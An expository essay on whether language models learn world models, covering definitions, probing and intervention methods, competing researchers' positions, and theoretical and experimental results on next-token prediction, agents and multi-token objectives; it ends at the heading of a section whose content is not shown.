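# Whether language models build world models, and what longer reasoning and external memory add

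## The question and its terms

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such networks. The text they learn from describes cities, chess games, chemical reactions, fictional families, and computer programs and their output. Researchers disagree about whether a network that learns to predict this text also builds a model of the world it describes, or only becomes very good at predicting text. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025) reports in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* that language-processing researchers surveyed in 2022 split almost evenly over whether a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

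Since that survey, models have begun to write out long reasoning before they answer, and the software around them now lets them keep notes and look things up. A network that lacks a model of some world after training might conceivably build one while working on a problem, or write one down. The dispute therefore now also covers what longer reasoning and external memory add.

### How a language model works

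Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network takes the tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}$ and computes a probability for each possible next token, $P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might give the highest probability to "be". The software picks a token, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the longer sequence. Repeating these steps produces whole essays and computer programs.

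Each such run is a forward pass. Every token enters as a list of numbers (a vector), and the vectors pass through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates a token's vector with information from other tokens, weighted by relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" should take in something from "class". The numbers the layers produce are the network's internal activations, and they change with each text. The weights, which govern how each layer transforms its input, stay the same. Because the number of layers is fixed, a single forward pass cannot take more steps over a hard question than over an easy one.

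Training sets the weights. The network reads real text, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the loss

$$L = -\sum_i \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}),$$

which is large wherever the network gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. This is next-token prediction. Nothing in the formula refers to cities or chess boards. After trillions of words, the result is a base model, good at plausible continuations and bad at following instructions.

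Companies then train the base model further, on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked. They also use reinforcement learning, which trains the model on a score for the outcome instead of a text to imitate. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the usual method in a November 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*. The model takes thousands of actions or thoughts to attempt a problem, a grader scores the solution, and that score becomes the training signal for every step. The resulting model has been trained to reach correct answers as well as to imitate text from the internet.

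After training, the weights normally stay frozen while people use the model, so new information has to come in through the context, meaning the tokens that the model can read at the current step. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Khurram Javed, a reinforcement-learning researcher, says that more context changes the model's state, and that the model has already learned how to react to such changes but learns nothing further.

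Runtime is the computation that a system uses on one problem after training. The most common way to lengthen it is a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that the model writes before its answer and can read back. In latent reasoning, the extra computation stays in internal vectors rather than in words, for instance by running the same layers several times. External memory is a store outside both the weights and the current context, such as a file of notes, that the model can write to and read from later. Learned memory consists of weights, or a fixed-size internal state, that the system keeps updating during use. A harness is the software that manages a model's context, tools and memory.

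### Three things that people call a world model

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera films a real living room, a neural network turns the pictures into signals for the motors, and a floor plan shows the robot as a dot. This simple example covers all the senses of "world model" that matter here.

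The state of a world is the set of facts at one moment that determine what can happen next, or how likely each outcome is. For the vacuum cleaner, the state is roughly where the dot is and which way it faces. If an engineer can compute the dot's position from the controller's activations with a simple formula, the controller has a *state representation*. This is the weakest thing anyone calls a world model, and it involves no prediction.

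A *dynamics model* predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The dot is here, the robot drives half a metre forward, so the dot will be there, or up against the sofa. The AI researcher Yann LeCun uses "world model" in this sense. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told his audience in April that such a model takes the current state and an imagined action and predicts what follows, and that a system which has one can plan. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the world's own behaviour as

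$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, e), \qquad o_t \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, e),$$

where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $a_t$ the action, $e$ the environment, and $o_t$ the observation, which may show only part of the state. The camera picture is $o_t$. The robot never sees the floor plan.

Suppose the robot is moved to the flat next door. A controller that had memorised where each movement leads from every spot in the old living room would have a perfect dynamics model of that room, but it could not predict where movements lead in the new flat. It lacks a *rule-level model*, a compact account of how the world works that carries over to new tasks and to interventions. Such an account would include rules such as that walls stop robots, rugs slow them down, and a bigger left wheel makes them veer right. In Zhu's notation, the move changes $e$, and a controller with the rules needs only a quick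 look around before it can operate in the new flat.

Jacob Andreas of MIT has proposed a similar ladder, which Mitchell retells with the solar system. The bottom rung is a table of stored answers. A map of the planets shows which one is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork device with moving arms, also shows where Mercury and Earth will be tomorrow. Only a gravitational simulator can show how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier. The rungs match the three senses above only loosely. In Mitchell's version, a model's ability to track who is doing what in a story belongs on the orrery's rung. Here, keeping track of the present situation counts as state representation until someone shows that the model can also predict.

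### A definition that experimenters can use

Li and colleagues wanted a definition of a world model that an experiment could test, and they deliberately made it easy to meet. It covers only states, and they leave the effects of actions to future work. The definition uses several symbols, each of which corresponds to something in the living room example.

| Symbol | What it stands for | In the vacuum cleaner |
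|---|---|---|
| $W$ | the world | the real living room |
| $\alpha: W \to X$ | observation | the camera |
| $X$ | the network's input | the picture |
| $f_1: X \to Z$ | the first part of the network | the early layers |
| $Z$ | internal activations | the numbers in a middle layer |
| $f_2: Z \to Y$ | the rest of the network | the later layers |
| $Y$ | the output | signals to the motors |
| $M$ | the simplified world | the dot on the floor plan |
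| $\varphi_1: W \to M$ | the simplification | marking the robot's place on the plan |
| $g: Z \to M$ | a readout | a simple formula applied to the activations |

The activations contain the world model $M$ if

$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha.$$

The robot's position can be marked on the plan in two ways. A person can measure where the robot stands and mark the spot, or the camera can take a picture, the early layers can process it, and the engineer can apply $g$ to the result. If both methods give the same spot wherever the robot stands, the network's computation passes through a simplified version of the room. In practice nobody expects exact agreement, and Li and colleagues accept a good approximation, but note that the model then explains only part of what the network does.

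The definition is empty unless both $\varphi_1$ and $g$ are simple. With no limit on $g$, anyone could pick an arbitrary function of the activations and call its output $M$. "Simple" usually means linear for $g$, but for $\varphi_1$ it may mean only "something a person could describe", which Li and colleagues concede is vague.

Many trivial cases still qualify, and they add conditions to exclude these. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could read $M$ straight from the input. If a beacon on the ceiling broadcast the robot's coordinates to the network, finding those coordinates in a middle layer would not count as finding a learned world model. This condition matters for language models because plain counts of which words occur near which others already contain a rough linear model of facts such as which capital belongs to which country. A map of the world found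 inside a language model might therefore have been in the data from the start. Their other example is a system whose state has $n$ dimensions, from which a single number is recorded at each moment. Under mild conditions, a theorem of the mathematician Floris Takens implies that windows of $2n+1$ successive readings already reproduce the shape of the full dynamics, before any network processes them.

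A world model is *emergent* if no simple function could read $M$ from the output either. The condition excludes a robot trained to announce its coordinates, which has to represent them internally to do so. (This sense of *emergent* is unrelated to abilities that appear suddenly during training.) A world model is *causal* if some aspect of the output depends on it, and *causally complete* if it determines the output entirely, as the dot determines the vacuum cleaner's motion. Li and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will find a complete world model inside ChatGPT. For general-purpose systems, they expect at most *local* world models, which work only in some situations.

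The definition depends on what is inside the network, not on how accurately it predicts. Li and colleagues explain why with the example of a program that stores the resulting board for every possible sequence of moves in tic-tac-toe. There are at most $9! = 362{,}880$ orders in which to fill the nine squares, so the table fits easily on a phone. The program predicts every next board perfectly, yet it seems unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. It doesn't represent rows, turns or wins, and it can't predict anything on a four-by-four board. A program can therefore predict a small enough world perfectly without having a world model, so the interesting cases are worlds too big to store in a table.

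### Probes and interventions

To check such a definition on a real network, researchers train a probe to serve as the readout $g$. They run the network on many inputs, record the activations, and label each recording with a fact about the world, such as the robot's true position. Then they fit a simple function from activations to labels and test it on recordings they did not use to fit it.

A good result from a probe can mislead because the probe may compute the answer itself. Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), considers a network that reads the moves of a board game and whose activations hold only a compressed copy of those moves. A powerful enough probe could unpack the moves and work out the board, and we would wrongly conclude that the network had represented it. Experimenters therefore prefer linear probes. They can also scramble the input with a random function and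 check whether a probe does just as well on the result.

The network may also carry information that it never uses. If half of the activations encode a floor plan but the later layers read only the other half, the probe will find the floor plan even though it has no effect on where the robot goes. Millière and Buckner make the same point when they call decoding merely correlational.

Researchers can address this second problem with an intervention, in which they change an activation by hand and watch the output. In a case that Li and colleagues discuss at length, Alec Radford and co-workers trained a network in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found one neuron that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative reviews when they held the neuron at zero and positive ones when they held it at one. So the neuron is a causal model of one small part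 of the world, the reviewer's mood, though it generally cannot determine the next character. A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a network may store the same information in several layers, and if only one is changed, the others may still control the output.

### What "beyond next-token prediction" might mean

People often say that language models have gone "beyond next-token prediction", or that they never will, but they use the phrase to make largely unrelated claims.

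The claim that a model is more than a next-token predictor can be read in three ways. It may be about the training objective, in which case it is true of every model trained with reinforcement learning but doesn't directly show what the network represents. It may be about the form of the output, since some systems predict video frames, or the next state as a vector, and emit no tokens. A chatbot still emits tokens, however much reinforcement learning it has had. Or the claim may be that the network has learned something richer than its objective specifies. The world-model dispute is about this third reading. The other two matter to it only to the extent that a new objective or a new kind of output changes what the network learns.

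Arguments go wrong when they switch between the readings. Millière and Buckner identify a "redescription fallacy", the inference that because training minimises next-token error, the model only predicts tokens and so cannot reason. This inference treats the training objective as a full description of the system and leaves out the later training. Rejecting it leaves the question open, because the fact that an objective allows a world model is not evidence that the system has one.

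Zhu gives a reason to think that text at least provides the right kind of training, because next-token prediction becomes a different task depending on the preceding text. "She let go of the glass and it..." trains a model to predict consequences. "The glass lay in pieces because she..." trains it to infer an action from its outcome, and "The fuse had blown, so the electrician..." trains it to choose an action. The training objective doesn't determine whether a network does these tasks with rules or with a large collection of associations.

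### The positions

Bender and Koller (2020) make the most sweeping denial in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes, and meaning as a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$ between expressions and the intents that speakers use them to convey (this $M$ is unrelated to the floor plan). Intents concern things outside language. They argue that a system trained on form alone cannot learn the relation, even in principle, because it is given only the expressions $E$.

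In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages over an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one speaker. It can manage small talk, but when the other speaker sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can only reply with the sort of praise it has overheard. It also has no idea what she means when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks.

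The octopus is at a disadvantage, though, because it overhears only two people, whereas a language model reads what millions have written about rope, sticks and bears. More text could improve its performance without answering the argument from principle. That argument concerns the link between words and things, not structure. An octopus that could never pick out a coconut might still keep an accurate record of who is on which island and what they have built. Bender and Koller's companion example is closer to the world-model question. They take the meaning of a Java program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs, so their thesis implies that a model that reads only source code could never learn what programs do. Experiments can test this claim. If Bender and Koller are right, longer reasoning and more memory should not help either, because a chain of thought and a file of notes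 are just more form, and the model would need access to something other than text.

LeCun's objections are more practical. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) quotes him calling language models "completely useless, essentially" on real signals such as video or industrial sensors. At Brown he complained that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcomes of their own actions. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he says machines need, among other things, world models learned from sensory input, consistent memory, and planning. In Gamble's *AI for the Real World* he says that language models cannot really search for an answer, and he regards the chain of thought as a very inefficient way to push a predictor towards reasoning, which he takes to be internal simulation. He has also argued that small errors compound as the output grows. On this view, extra runtime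 helps once there is a dynamics model to search through, and memory should be part of the design from the beginning. LeCun has a stake in the question, as executive chairman of AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to build such systems.

In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, claims that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. His reason is that they mimic people, who have models of the world. Patel objected that a language model in training does make a prediction, of the next token, and then updates on the error. Sutton answered that the next token is the model's own action, not the world's response to that action. Patel also pointed to chains of thought in which a model identifies a mistake and starts over. Sutton kept his position but made an exception for mathematics,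 where the rules are given and working out their consequences resembles ordinary planning.

His reply about the next token is weaker than it sounds. During pretraining the next token is whatever the writer put there, and often enough the writer was reporting what the world did. His point about learning during use is harder to dismiss. In the Sequoia Capital conversation he keeps coming back to the fact that the weights never change once a model is running. By his lights runtime can help where the rules are already known, and notes in the context are no substitute for learning. Real learned memory would be. Javed admits that the naive version, in which a model updates all its weights on each new example, wrecks what it knew before. (The two of them have founded a company to fix this.)

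Sutskever took the opposite view in March 2023, when he told Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. He argued that the statistics of text are caused by people who have thoughts and feelings and do things in certain ways, and that the way to compress those statistics is to get at their causes. On this view, the network gets its world model from pretraining, and runtime lets it use what it already has. He said that models at the time were quite good at multi-step reasoning when they could "think out loud" but bad at it otherwise. He also said that retrieval from a store outside the model "seems promising".

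By November 2025 his emphasis had changed. He still described the training text as the world that people project onto text, but he now thought that models generalise dramatically worse than people do. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, while another practises for 100, does nearly as well, and has the better career. The two statements are compatible if good prediction produces rich representations of states but leaves the rules that carry over to new tasks only partly learned.

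Mitchell suspects that much of what looks like a world model is a large collection of narrow heuristics, some of which contradict each other. Her warning examples come from older networks, such as one that judged photographs of skin lesions and learned to associate rulers with cancer, because doctors had tended to photograph malignant lesions next to a ruler. Researchers who closely studied networks trained on the board game Othello also found many local rules. In February 2025 Mitchell concluded that there was still no strong evidence that language models have abstract world models. Quanta Magazine makes the fair point that heuristics can still be useful when a network has room for a vast number of them.

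A learner's inductive bias is the kind of function it tends to settle on when it has little data. Mitchell guesses that people form abstract models because their small working memory, slow processing and limited energy force them to. A machine that can store a million special cases doesn't have the same limits, which makes her view relevant to runtime and memory. If she is right, giving a model more memory could remove the constraint that would have led it to learn the general rule.

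## What next-token prediction requires a network to represent

Sutskever claims that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality behind it. The mathematical counterpart of this claim is a short argument about which histories a perfect predictor must treat differently. The argument is sound, but it establishes less than Sutskever claims, because it constrains what a network outputs and implies little about what the network stores.

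### From the next token to the whole future

Write $h$ for the tokens so far. Averaged over many texts that begin with $h$, the loss $-\log P(x \mid h)$ is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often each token really follows $h$. Suppose a network reaches this minimum after every history that can occur. The chain rule of probability then gives its probability for any longer continuation:

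$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_k \mid h) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(x_i \mid h, x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}).$$

Each factor on the right is an exact next-token prediction, so the network's probabilities for the next hundred tokens are also exact, even though training scored only its predictions of the next token.

Suppose two histories, $h$ and $h'$, have different futures, meaning that some continuation is more likely after one than after the other. The probability of that continuation is the product of its next-token probabilities, so at least one of these must differ between the two histories. To predict accurately, the network has to give different next-token probabilities at some point in the continuation, depending on whether the text began with $h$ or $h'$.

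We can group histories that give the same odds for every possible future. Each group is a state in the sense used so far, except that it leaves out anything that never affects the text, such as the colour of a wall that no text mentions. A perfect predictor has to behave as if it kept track of which group the history belongs to.

A recurrent network also has to store the group in its internal state. It reads one token at a time, and that state is the only way earlier tokens can affect later outputs. If two histories left the same internal state, all later outputs would be the same. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, has attention layers that can reread the whole context at every step, so the vector at the current token only has to support one prediction. When the next token arrives, the network can work out the state again from the text, so no single activation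 ever has to hold the full state.

The argument also doesn't establish how the network gets its answers. An enormous table of histories and next-token probabilities would satisfy it, just as the stored tic-tac-toe boards did.

### A walker on five positions

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, use a world small enough to check by hand. A walker starts at position 1 on a line of up to five positions, and each token records a move: left, stay or right. Left is illegal at position 1 and right is illegal at the far end. The walker picks at random among its legal moves, each with equal probability. With five positions, the odds are these:

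| Position | Legal next moves | Chance of "left, left" | Chance of "right, right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay, right | 0 | 1/6 |
| 2 | left, stay, right | 0 | 1/9 |
| 3 | left, stay, right | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| 4 | left, stay, right | 1/9 | 0 |
| 5 | left, stay | 1/6 | 0 |

Grouping the positions by their legal next moves gives only three classes, {1}, {2, 3, 4} and {5}. The correct prediction at positions 2, 3 and 4 is the same, one third for each move, so telling them apart does not lower the loss at that step. But these positions allow different sequences of moves, since two lefts in a row are impossible from 2 and two rights in a row are impossible from 4.

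Suppose the next token turns out to be "left". A walker that was at 2 is now at 1, where another left is illegal, while a walker that was at 3 is now at 2 and can still go either way. A recurrent network must already have carried the difference between 2 and 3. A transformer can leave it until now and count, because the position is always 1 plus the number of rights minus the number of lefts. So its vector at the earlier token could have held nothing finer than the three classes. (Vafa and colleagues found that trained networks do lean towards this coarser grouping when they learn new tasks.)

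The argument also depends on the predictor being perfect. If the line had a thousand positions, the walker would spend only about 0.13 per cent of a long walk at the two ends. A network that ignores position and always assigns each move a probability of one third would be wrong only at the ends. Its average loss would be about 0.05 per cent above the minimum, and it would propose an illegal move roughly once in 2,250 steps. A network can therefore score very well without representing the state at all, if the situations where the state matters are rare enough.

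### Belief states

The walker's moves reveal its position exactly, but most text leaves the state of its world partly uncertain. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) studies this case using hidden Markov processes. A hidden Markov process is a machine that jumps between hidden states and emits a token at each jump. An observer sees only the tokens, so the best she can do is keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to each hidden state, and update it as tokens arrive. To predict well, she has to learn how the machine works and infer its current state.

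One of their examples emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and starts again. Call the three hidden states $S_0$, $S_1$ and $S_R$. For each token $x$ there is a matrix $T^{(x)}$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the machine, when in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. With the states in that order,

$$T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ \tfrac{1}{2} & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

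If $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, the belief after seeing $x$ is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. An observer with no information starts at $\eta = (\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$. She sees a 1. The numerator is $(\tfrac16, 0, \tfrac13)$, which sums to $\tfrac12$, so her new belief is $(\tfrac13, 0, \tfrac23)$. The machine can't have been in $S_0$, which always emits 0, and $S_1$ emits a 1 twice as often as $S_R$ does. If she then sees another 1, her belief becomes $(1, 0, 0)$. The second 1 must have been the random bit, and the next token is certainly 0.

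Before seeing anything, the observer gives 0 and 1 equal chances. After seeing "01" she also gives them equal chances, because the machine is about to emit its random bit. The expected loss on the next token is the same in both cases, but her belief states differ because after "01" she also knows which token will follow the random bit.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers (four layers, 64 numbers per token) on such processes and fitted a linear function from the activations to the belief states. For a process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The linear function recovered this fractal from the last layer, and the pattern emerged gradually during training. The function still recovered the fractal when they fitted it on a fifth of the inputs and tested it on the rest, but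 not when they shuffled which belief went with which input.

In that process, the next-token predictions already closely match the beliefs, so it can't show that a network keeps more than it immediately needs. A second process can show this, because many of its 36 belief states share a next-token prediction. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. Distances between the network's representations tracked distances between belief states closely ($R^2 = 0.95$) and distances between next-token predictions poorly ($R^2 = 0.31$). However, the linear function could not recover the beliefs from the last layer or any other single layer. It worked only when Shai and colleagues joined the activations of all layers. This fits the point about transformers, since the last layer is used for only one prediction, but joining the layers also makes the test easier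 to pass, because the function then has several times as many inputs.

In these experiments, training networks on the next token did produce information about the further future. Shai and colleagues caution that the theorem that settles the matter for recurrent networks has a "much less obvious" implication for transformers, and they did not test whether their networks compute the update above. Their machines had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For a board game, the space of beliefs would have more dimensions than the activations do, so a network would have to compress it somehow. They also mention that someone has set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solves the second process without a linear layout of beliefs, which means perfect prediction does not require the layout that training produced.

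*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) suggests why a transformer might represent more than it needs for prediction. Its walkers move on a two-dimensional grid and must be at a fixed endpoint after 20 steps. In one version, obstacles leave three separate positions with identical odds for the next move, although only one of the three is the endpoint. Just after the first attention layer, the transformers' activations still differed between these positions. The attention layer gives every earlier move about the same weight, and each move contributes a vector for its direction, so the average is the walker's displacement divided by the number of steps. This does in one operation the same count that solves the five-position line. Later layers then turn the position into odds for the next step. Sixty recurrent networks reached the same optimal loss,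 and probes could read the position from them as well, but it was mixed in with other information. This suggests that the transformers' clearer representation of position comes from their architecture as much as from the training objective.

### When training on correct text hides the need to plan

The chain-rule argument describes the minimum of the loss, which training does not always reach. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a task on which training fails to reach it.

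A star graph has several arms that run out from a central node. The network reads a shuffled list of the graph's edges, along with the start (the centre) and a goal at the tip of one arm, and has to write out the path from start to goal. Only the first step is hard, because many edges leave the centre, while each later step follows the only edge leading outwards. A reliable method is to trace the one path back from the goal and write it in reverse.

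During training, the network predicts each token from the *correct* tokens before it, a practice known as teacher forcing. When it predicts the third node, for example, its input already includes the second. It can therefore predict every node after the first step by looking up which edge leaves the previous node, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner. Once the network has learned the cheat, only the first step provides a training signal for learning the backwards method. With $D$ arms, a network that cheats has a loss of $\log D$ at the first step of each path and zero loss at every other step.

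When the network has to write the path on its own, it picks an arm at random and follows it without error, even if it leads to the wrong tip. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports that three quite different networks did no better than chance in the original experiments, even with two arms and a length of five. More data of the same kind may not help, because the shortcut would also predict the easy tokens in an infinite dataset.

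This is consistent with the chain rule, because a network at chance on the first step is not a perfect predictor and has a higher loss than one. But the extra loss is small and comes from a single token, the only one that requires looking ahead. If the same path were written from goal to start, every step would be a simple lookup, because each node has only one neighbour closer to the centre. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) adds that one mistake at the hard token can lead to a cascade of errors during generation, because the network continues from its own wrong output.

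It is uncertain how widely this problem matters. Bachmann and Nagarajan tried hiding the correct earlier tokens during training, which removes the cheat, but according to the follow-up this did not work consistently. The claim that the problem extends to more complex planning tasks is also a conjecture in the follow-up. The star is an unusually pure case, and ordinary text may contain enough other clues about where a passage is heading to make up for the problem.

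### Agents that can reach many goals

A different argument starts from a system's abilities rather than its predictions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals contains a dynamics model, and that anyone who can query the agent can extract that model.

Their environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities. Write $p$ for any one of these, the chance that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. From every state the agent can eventually get to every other. The agent sees the full state, and it maps its history and a goal to one definite action. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then the hall", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the length of the longest sequence.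 The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable chance. Under these assumptions its choices determine an estimate $\hat{p}$ of each such $p$, and the error is at most

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{1-\delta} \cdot \frac{p(1-p)}{n-1}}.$$

The proof shows how to infer probabilities from an agent's choices. For example, suppose an experimenter wants to know the chance $p$ that pressing a button opens a door. She gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways: start by moving left and then have the door open *at most* $k$ times in $N$ presses, or start by moving right and then have it open *more than* $k$ times. A competent agent starts in the direction of the likelier outcome, so as $k$ increases, it switches from right to left near $k = pN$. The experimenter can therefore estimate $p$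 by dividing the switching point by $N$, using only the agent's first moves and without examining its internals.

For $p = 0.35$ and a shortfall of $\delta = 0.1$, the bound guarantees an estimate within about 0.07 of the true probability at a depth of 101, and within about 0.007 at a depth of 10,001. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If the true chance is one in a thousand, the bound at depth 101 is almost five times as large as the chance itself, so an agent could be competent without knowing even roughly how often the event happens. A second theorem covers agents that only need the right result immediately after their first action. These agents can be optimal even though their choices give no information about the transition probabilities.

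Richens and colleagues tested a version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the extracted model's average error was still low, and it shrank as the agents mastered deeper goals.

The theorem shows that the agent "contains" a world model in the sense that its choices, taken together, carry the information. Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. A huge table of correct actions for every goal and history would qualify, whereas the definition from Li and colleagues requires a simple readout from the activations.

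Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, as long as $\delta$ is below one half, and to agents that see only part of the state. His proof also makes the result look stranger, because the goals have no deadline. After the first move, an agent can wander at random until the right situations come up, so it needs only enough arithmetic to choose that move. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. He adds that his goals refer to the hidden state, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A language model that works through text is closer to this situation.

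Another objection concerns uneven skill. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent is not competent across the whole set of goals, one can construct an environment that differs from the real one in at least one transition but would make the same behaviour look just as competent. The behaviour therefore doesn't determine the world model. The paper argues for certifying an agent's knowledge locally instead, around bottlenecks where its choices are close to optimal. This seems a more realistic way to apply the idea to language models, since their skills are known to be uneven.

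### What watching cannot settle about causes

A complete set of transition probabilities does not always determine what causes what. Richens and colleagues note that if the state consists of two variables, $X$ and $Y$, almost any transition probabilities are compatible both with $X$ causing $Y$ and with $Y$ causing $X$.

The same limit applies to a predictor of text. Suppose a log records every minute whether lamp A and lamp B are on. Each is on half the time, and they agree 90 per cent of the time. After reading "A on", a perfect predictor gives "B on" a probability of 0.9. The log could be the same whether A drives B, with occasional faults, or B drives A. But if somebody switches A on by hand, the probability that B is on is 0.9 if A drives B and 0.5 if B drives A. A longer log wouldn't help to show which wiring produced it.

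Hidden mechanisms raise a similar problem. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many different hidden Markov processes can generate the same stream of tokens, so prediction determines which histories a network should group together but not which process produced them. Vafa and colleagues illustrate the difference with astronomy. Kepler's ellipses predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, but only Newton's laws explained the orbits and applied to other problems. A network that only has to predict positions may do well with something like the ellipses.

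But people on the internet also report interventions, such as "I unplugged lamp A and lamp B stayed on", and a network that predicts such sentences well has to get the wiring right. Such reports can therefore teach causes even to a reader who never runs an experiment. The limit remains where nobody reports an intervention, or where the writers leave out why they acted. If doctors gave an effective drug mainly to their sickest patients, a network that predicted the records well would predict deaths after the drug, and a system that chose treatments from those predictions would avoid it.

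An agent that has to cope with changes in its environment needs to know more than a predictor does. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that adapts to a large enough range of such changes must have learned the environment's causal structure. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* gives the intuition. To keep steering an outcome while things upstream of it change, an agent must account for how those things affect the outcome, then for what affects them, and so on. Handling new environments therefore requires strictly more knowledge than handling new goals in a familiar one. This distinction is close to the one between a rule-level model and a dynamics model.

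### Changing the training objective

One way to demand more of a network at each step is multi-token prediction, in which it has to predict several upcoming tokens from its current activations. This adds nothing at the optimum, because by the chain rule a perfect next-token predictor already gives the right probabilities for longer sequences. But it does stop the transformer from merging positions 2, 3 and 4 on the five-position line. The chance that the move *after* next is a left is 2/9 from position 2, 1/3 from position 3 and 7/18 from position 4, and the network has to give these different probabilities from its current activations. Shai and colleagues predicted that multi-token training would change how belief states spread across the layers but leave the beliefs themselves the same.

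Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained six-layer transformers to find routes on 100-node graphs and measured how similar the activations were for pairs of histories. When two histories shared a goal and a next position, the similarity rose from 0.29 with next-token training to 0.44 with four-token training on random graphs, and from 0.22 to 0.32 on street-like graphs. They interpreted this as the network compressing many histories into one belief state.

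The paper's own figures complicate this reading. A good state representation should also keep different states apart. On the random graphs, the similarity between histories with the same goal but different next positions rose from 0.11 to 0.30, more than the similarity between histories in the same state, so the gap between the two narrowed. On the street-like graphs, the gap widened from 0.13 to 0.20. Multi-token training therefore improved the representation on the street-like graphs, but on the random graphs it mostly made the representations of all histories with the same goal more similar.

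Zhong and colleagues identify a mechanism that would produce this. In a toy example with two routes, $A \to C \to E$ and $B \to D \to E$, $C$ and $D$ both lead to $E$, so training on two tokens at once strengthened the step $A \to D$, which never occurs in the data. They call this a structural hallucination. Their fix adds two terms to the loss. One pulls the network's predicted future activation towards the activation it later computes at that position, and the other pulls it towards the vector for the correct future token. On street-like graphs this increased the gap a little further, to 0.23, but on random graphs the gap shrank again, to 0.12. They also report fewer illegal steps and more robustness on data from Manhattan taxi rides.

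*From Tokens to States*, an opinion paper by Dubois (2026), places such methods on a continuum. Multi-token prediction is followed by future-summary prediction, where the network predicts a compressed description of the text to come, and then by next-latent prediction, where a transformer learns to predict its own next internal vector. Joint-embedding architectures, LeCun's preferred design, are at the far end and predict an internal representation of the next observation given an action. Dubois cites gains for each of the first three methods, including 15 per cent on a coding benchmark for multi-token prediction, better mathematics and reasoning for future-summary prediction at 3 to 8 billion weights, and better planning for next-latent prediction. However, a network can improve its task scores without representing states any better. A network trained to predict internal vectors could also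 make the prediction trivial by giving every situation the same vector, so something else, such as a token loss, has to prevent that.

The results from 2025 and 2026 show that the objective changes how a network organizes information, sometimes for the better, but they don't yet show a general improvement in state representations. Joint-embedding prediction differs more fundamentally because it needs records that pair observations with the actions that led to them. Dubois estimates that about $10^9$ such samples are available, compared with $10^{13}$ tokens of text. If the actions don't simply follow from what is already happening, these records can resolve questions like the one about the lamps, which no change to the loss can resolve from the log alone.

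## What more computation and memory can add in theory

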